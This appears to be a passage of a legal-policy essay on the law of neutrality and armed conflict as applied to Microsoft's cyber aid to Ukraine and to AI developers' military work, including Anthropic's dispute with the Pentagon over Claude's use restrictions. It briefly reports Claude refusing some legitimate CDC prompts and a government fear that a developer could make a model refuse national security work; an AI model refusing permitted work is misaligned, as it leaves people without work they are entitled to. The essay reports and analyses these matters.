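All of this applies most clearly to staff in Kyiv, and some security companies did send people to Ukraine. For staff at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, the first question is whether Russia may use force in the United States at all. The UN Charter prohibits force against another state unless the Security Council authorizes it or the state using it is defending itself against an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a private group's acts, let alone one employee's, can ever amount to an armed attack. Even if they can, Russia would struggle to claim self-defense in a war of aggression it had started,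 as Schmitt pointed out. Gill added that force would have to be the only remedy available to Russia.

If Russia struck Redmond anyway, the strike would start an armed conflict with the United States. International humanitarian law would then apply to the strike, so Russia would still need to show that the employees were direct participants or that the building was a military objective. An employee in Redmond therefore has two legal protections, while a colleague in Kyiv has one. Neither protection stops Russia from bringing criminal charges, imposing sanctions or spying. In the first four months of the war, Microsoft saw Russian hackers try to break into targets outside Ukraine, and 20% of those targets were IT companies.

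### What neutrality requires of a state

The law of neutrality governs states that stay out of a war. Its main treaties are two Hague Conventions of 1907, one on land war and one on naval war. They bind governments rather than companies, and four of their rules matter here:

- A neutral state may not supply a belligerent, directly or indirectly, with warships, ammunition or "war material of any kind whatever".
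- It does not have to stop private exports of arms or of anything else an army can use.
- It does not have to stop belligerents from using telegraph cables, telephone lines or radio equipment on its territory, whether the state or a company owns them.
- If it does restrict these exports or communications, it must apply the restrictions impartially to both sides. It must also see that companies that own communications equipment do the same.

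The ban on supplying war material comes from the naval convention, but scholars also apply it to other kinds of warfare. Under these rules, the United States could not give Ukraine weapons, but an American company could sell Ukraine any number of them. If Microsoft acted alone, its help looks like a private export, and the United States did not have to prevent it.

Schmitt told Zero Day that if the United States lets Microsoft assist Ukraine, it breaches its own neutrality by permitting the un-neutral use of its territory. The Hague rules forbid a neutral state from letting belligerents move troops across its territory or form fighting units there, but that ban is hard to apply to a company selling a service, which the rule on private exports allows. Schmitt's argument would be stronger if staff were running military operations from American soil. Even then, according to Pwn All The Things,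 the United States could stay neutral by using its own criminal law to stop them. Russia would have a credible complaint only if the US government could not or would not act.

### Whether American approval broke the rules

Cherry Tang, an academic in Sydney, makes the fullest case that the United States breached neutrality. In *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (2026), she argues that the law of neutrality still binds every state outside an international armed conflict, whichever side started it. She writes that the UN Charter restricts the use of force but does not cover what other help a state may give, and that the Hague rules fill that gap.

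Her argument about Microsoft has two steps. First, a state can supply war material "indirectly" by approving or facilitating what a company does. The rule on private exports protects a government only if it takes no active part. Second, whether something counts as war material depends on its effect on the war, so even purely defensive software and intelligence can qualify. She cites a Swiss case from the First World War, in which two colonels regularly passed intelligence briefings to Germany and its allies. A Swiss military court found that this breached neutrality.

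Tang concludes that Microsoft's warnings had significant military value and that the US endorsement of its help "likely violates neutrality law". She adds that sharing cyber defense intelligence does not always breach that law, since it depends on what a state shares and how it affects the fighting. She also thinks the United States could probably justify a breach as a lawful countermeasure. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. Because Ukraine is the injured state, the United States would be acting on Ukraine's behalf, and the law on such collective countermeasures is still developing.

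Tang's argument is weakest on the American role. She accepts that political support alone is not a breach and that a state has to do something more, though perhaps not much more. She cites a 2023 speech in which a US defense official praised Microsoft's information sharing, but praise after the event did not contribute to the sharing. Her main example is the warning about FoxBlade, but Microsoft gave that warning directly to Ukraine before contacting the White House. The secret briefings that American agencies gave company executives are better evidence of an active role, but nobody has shown that they contributed to what Microsoft sent Ukraine. The Swiss colonels, unlike Microsoft's staff, were officers of the neutral state.

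Other lawyers reject Tang's starting point. Under qualified neutrality, a neutral state may give military help to the victim of aggression without joining the war. Gill traces the idea to the Second World War, when the United States supplied Britain for more than a year before entering the war. Ideally the Security Council would identify the aggressor, but Russia can veto its decisions. Supporters of qualified neutrality rely instead on a non-binding resolution in which the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion within a week.

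Some legal scholars go further and say that neutrality is now optional. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that when states outlawed war, they also ended the duty to treat both sides alike, so other states may arm Ukraine without becoming parties to the war unless they use force against Russia. Rebecca Ingber thinks keeping the old law of neutrality is dangerous because states can abuse it to justify refusing help or using force.

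Tang replies that only a minority of states, mostly Western, have adopted qualified neutrality over Ukraine. States that supplied weapons mostly cited Ukraine's right to defend itself and did not explain why neutrality law allowed the supplies. She also worries that in less clear cases, each government would simply declare its friend the victim. This is a serious objection to qualified neutrality as a general rule, but it is weaker in this war because Tang herself considers Ukraine a relatively clear victim.

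A narrower objection is that even if neutrality law applies, cyber information is not war material. Jeffrey Biller and Schmitt argued in 2019 that even malicious code is more like communication, partly because a neutral state can hardly pick it out from the other traffic on its networks. Tang answers that the difficulty of enforcing a ban does not determine what it covers. Biller and Schmitt's argument also fits Microsoft's case poorly, because it concerns code that passes through a neutral country, whereas Microsoft's analysts wrote warnings for one side. The comparison with communication might not help the United States much either, since the Hague rules require companies that restrict the use of their communications equipment to do so impartially.

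The dispute over Microsoft makes little practical difference for the United States, because the country openly gave Ukraine rocket launchers and ammunition, which are war material under any interpretation. If strict neutrality applies, supplying those weapons was a much clearer breach than any approval of Microsoft's work, and if qualified neutrality applies, both were lawful.

A breach of neutrality would not make Microsoft's offices a lawful target either. Before 1945, a belligerent might attack a neutral state that broke the rules, but the UN Charter now forbids that. Russia could protest, sue where a court has jurisdiction, or take peaceful countermeasures.

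### What Russia did, and what the Red Cross asks of companies

There is no sign that Russia has used any of these legal arguments against the companies. Schmitt said in 2022 that Russia had done nothing about their help. By 2026, according to Tang, no state had openly taken countermeasures over a breach of neutrality in any war. Russia had called Western military aid proof of a "proxy war" and threatened to retaliate, but had largely avoided direct escalation. In late 2022, Microsoft warned that a ransomware attack by Russia's hackers on transport and logistics companies in Poland might be the start of a wider campaign against Ukraine's suppliers. Russia had strong reasons to avoid a war with the United States whatever the law allowed, so its restraint does not show that it accepted the companies' help as lawful.

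The ICRC has tried to make companies consider, before a war starts, whether their staff could be taking part in it. Mauro Vignati, its adviser on warfare technology, said in 2022 that some of the technology and security companies he had spoken to had not known that their staff could lose protection. In 2023, according to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*, the organization asked companies to monitor how armies use their products and to limit military use of civilian services. It also wants them to keep military and civilian systems apart, warn employees about the risks and legal consequences of military work, and ensure that any voluntary measures they take in a war do not disrupt health care or humanitarian aid.

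Horowitz recommends that companies check whether any of their employees' work amounts to direct participation. Companies that want their staff to stay protected should stop such work and could tell the warring parties what they do. Vignati likewise wants companies to give employees clear limits and to describe their help publicly. Microsoft has published more than most about Ukraine, but when it describes its work as defensive, it doesn't say whether its staff personally fought Russian intruders on the army's networks, which is what an outsider would most need to know.

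## How far the case applies to AI companies

Microsoft used machine learning to block a wiper in Ukraine in 2022, but the current argument over AI in war is mostly about companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Two studies draw explicit lessons about AI from what private companies did in Ukraine, but neither discusses general-purpose models, so the case applies to them only by analogy.

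Fox and Probasco, summarizing their 2023 workshop of executives and former officials, stressed how quickly a single chief executive could decide to defend software from cyberattacks or supply Ukraine with AI processing, within days or sometimes hours. The participants did not expect companies to respond the same way in the next war. If China attacked Taiwan, many large American companies would have laboratories, suppliers, customers and employees in China. The executives said an international consensus would be important before they could act, and that sanctions and contracts would help.

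*Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025) argues that armies are coming to depend on companies that control the data and algorithms behind military decisions, and that these companies' interests may differ from the state's. Its main example is Palantir, a data analysis company that claims its software drives most targeting in Ukraine, though there is little independent evidence for this. The paper also describes how Ukraine regained some control by building its own battlefield system, Delta, but Delta still depends on the public cloud.

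### Microsoft in 2022 and Claude in 2026

The best-documented recent case is US forces' reported use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the war with Iran. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms on which the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The table compares this case with Microsoft's help to Ukraine.

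| | Microsoft in Ukraine | Claude in the US military |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive or offensive use | Defensive, including some help to military institutions | Both; the terms allowed offensive cyber operations |
| Who operates the system | Ukrainian staff, though Microsoft changed some settings remotely | The military and its contractors |
| Whether the customer is the victim of aggression | Yes | Hard to argue, since the United States and Israel attacked first |
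| Whether the company can see and stop the use | Largely, through data from Defender and control of updates | No |
| Updates during the war | New signatures, several times within hours | The company can supply new versions but cannot alter a deployed one |

The analogy is weakest on how much control the company has. Microsoft was useful because it could see attacks and respond to them. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the software that records them can't block anything. Anthropic's limits on military use are contract terms. A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but only before handing the model over.

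Developers are still closer to military work than this suggests. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses that included fighting, intelligence and logistics.

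A closer parallel to 2022 would be a developer giving an invaded country a model to find and repair flaws in its networks. The contracts Biddle described are all with the Pentagon, so they cannot show whether any developer has done this. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer could monitor its use and cut it off, much as Microsoft could, but if it ran on the country's own servers, the developer might have no more control than Anthropic has over Claude Gov.

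### When companies limited their help

SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, carried civilian and military communications in Ukraine after other networks went down. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had limited Ukraine's ability to control drones with Starlink. That September Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that he had refused an emergency request to activate the service as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. He believed Ukraine meant to sink the Russian fleet there, and he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war.

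In autumn 2025, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. According to Just Security, the Israeli military had reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to run an OpenAI language model. A cloud company can therefore interrupt a military's use of another company's AI.

SpaceX and Microsoft could act because they ran the services themselves. But even a company that runs the service may not know how a customer is using it. The Intercept reported that Google executives worried internally that they would be unable to tell how Israel's military was using their cloud.

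### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

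Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which lets the government exclude a company from defense work because of dangers such as spying or sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

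Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The war with Iran began the next day. Hegseth had allowed up to six months to phase out Claude, and The Intercept cites reports that Claude sped up American airstrikes. According to Fox News, the US military confirmed using AI tools in the war and said that humans made the final decisions. If that is right, the strikes did not obviously violate either of Anthropic's limits. Amodei had said that the company never objected to particular military operations.

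The government argues that a supplier should not be able to constrain an army. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

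Because the Pentagon relied on two different statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic had no back door into deployed models and that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The court found this hard to believe, partly because the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract after announcing the designation.

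On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon under the other statute. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

That fear makes sense for AI models in general, because any developer could train a future version to refuse military requests. There is little evidence that Anthropic in particular would do so secretly. The government cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The California court agreed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but objected to the government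 also punishing the company.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September, the department expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. Yet in August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

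### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's designation. It said the contract had more safeguards than any other, including Anthropic's, and ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it also wanted to calm relations between the government and AI developers. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed in early March to strengthen the contract's language on surveillance.

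On paper, these limits resemble the ones Anthropic lost its contract over. But OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes", so much depends on how the government interprets the law. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he had no confidence in the contract's language. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But the Pentagon did ask OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", according to documents described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

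xAI reportedly agreed to classified use of its model, Grok, without restrictions, according to Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*.

### Whether a data center that trained a model is a target

An AI company can train a model in one data center and run it for users in another, and the law of war may treat the two buildings differently. If a data center trained a model before the war and now does unrelated work, its past use does not make it a military objective. Bombing it would leave the military's copy running elsewhere, so the attacker would gain no definite advantage. A data center that runs the model for military operations is the clearest target because it contributes to them now.

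Retraining or updating a model during the war can also make a data center a target. The Intercept raised the example of an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana, with 500,000 chips that helped build Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international law scholar, said the site could be targetable if it were currently training a model used in military operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects. The site would also lack the protection Microsoft's headquarters had in 2022 from being in a country that was not a party to the war, because the United States was a party to the war with Iran.

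The hardest case is a data center training the next version of a model for all customers, including an army. An attacker could argue that the site's purpose is partly military, since the law considers planned use as well as current use. But the expected contribution to military action has to be more than speculative, so the argument is strong if the army has already arranged to use the new version in its operations and weak if the army might buy it someday.

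### Staff who refine targeting models or start automated tasks

Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive adversary may argue that employees who refine AI models for identifying military targets are taking a direct part in hostilities. The main obstacle to that argument is showing that this work directly causes harm. An engineer who makes a model better at recognizing rocket launchers is in much the same position as an ammunition worker, because someone else has to choose a target and fire.

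The answer changes when the work is part of a particular operation. An engineer who adjusts the model to find the launchers at one base for a raid the next morning has probably taken part in the raid. Frequent updates make it harder to distinguish this kind of work from general production. If engineers correct the model every evening using the day's strikes, and the army uses the new version at dawn, their work no longer looks like general production. A model tuned to find one enemy's launchers is also much more clearly linked to one side of the war than Microsoft's signatures were.

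AI also makes it easier for an employee to start a task and leave. Suppose someone at a security company sets an AI agent to hunt for Russian intruders on a Ukrainian army network, and it works alone for a week. If starting the agent counts as direct participation in hostilities, that participation should end when the employee's own role ends. Similarly, a civilian who lays a mine and goes home regains protection from attack while the mine is still armed, because attacking that person would not disarm it. The servers running the agent could remain a lawful target all week, though.

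An employee who approves the agent's actions or changes its instructions still has an active role, but one who is only on call probably regains protection between interventions.

### Whether companies should decide

In the Ukraine case, the best argument for company discretion is speed. Microsoft warned Kyiv about FoxBlade without waiting for a government contract. But a chief executive who can start a service within hours can refuse or stop one just as fast, as Musk's decision about Sevastopol shows.

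Another argument is that companies can refuse to take part in unlawful acts. Hardly anyone disputes this openly, and the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. The disagreement is about uses that a developer considers dangerous but that are lawful, or that government lawyers call lawful. Developers know things about their models that a customer may not, including how those models fail. This knowledge supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance, which depends more on a judgment about what the law should forbid.

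*Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* argues that "lawful purposes" is an empty limit, because its meaning can depend on classified interpretations and a company cannot check what happens inside classified systems. Anthropic's approach has the same verification problem, since the company can't check whether the military respects its two restrictions. Courts could still enforce a written restriction if officials broke it, but only if someone discovered the violation.

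Critics of leaving these decisions to companies object that nobody elected their executives. Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that democracy cannot depend on the goodwill of chief executives. When she joined OpenAI in 2021, the company banned all military use, but in 2024 it replaced the ban with vaguer language. She notes that Amodei, too, has left open the possibility of supporting fully autonomous weapons once they are reliable enough. Anthropic, by contrast, argued in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

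A company's power over a customer depends on whether the customer can switch suppliers. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model integrated into the US military's classified systems, yet the Pentagon expected to replace it within about eight months. Losing a supplier was expensive and inconvenient for the United States, but it did not threaten the country's survival. Ukraine, by contrast, had no comparable substitute for Starlink in 2022.

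Timing also matters, because a government that knows a company's limits in advance can plan around them. Anthropic stated its restrictions in a contract before the war with Iran and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Ukraine made its request about Sevastopol in an emergency and had no time to find another network when Musk refused.
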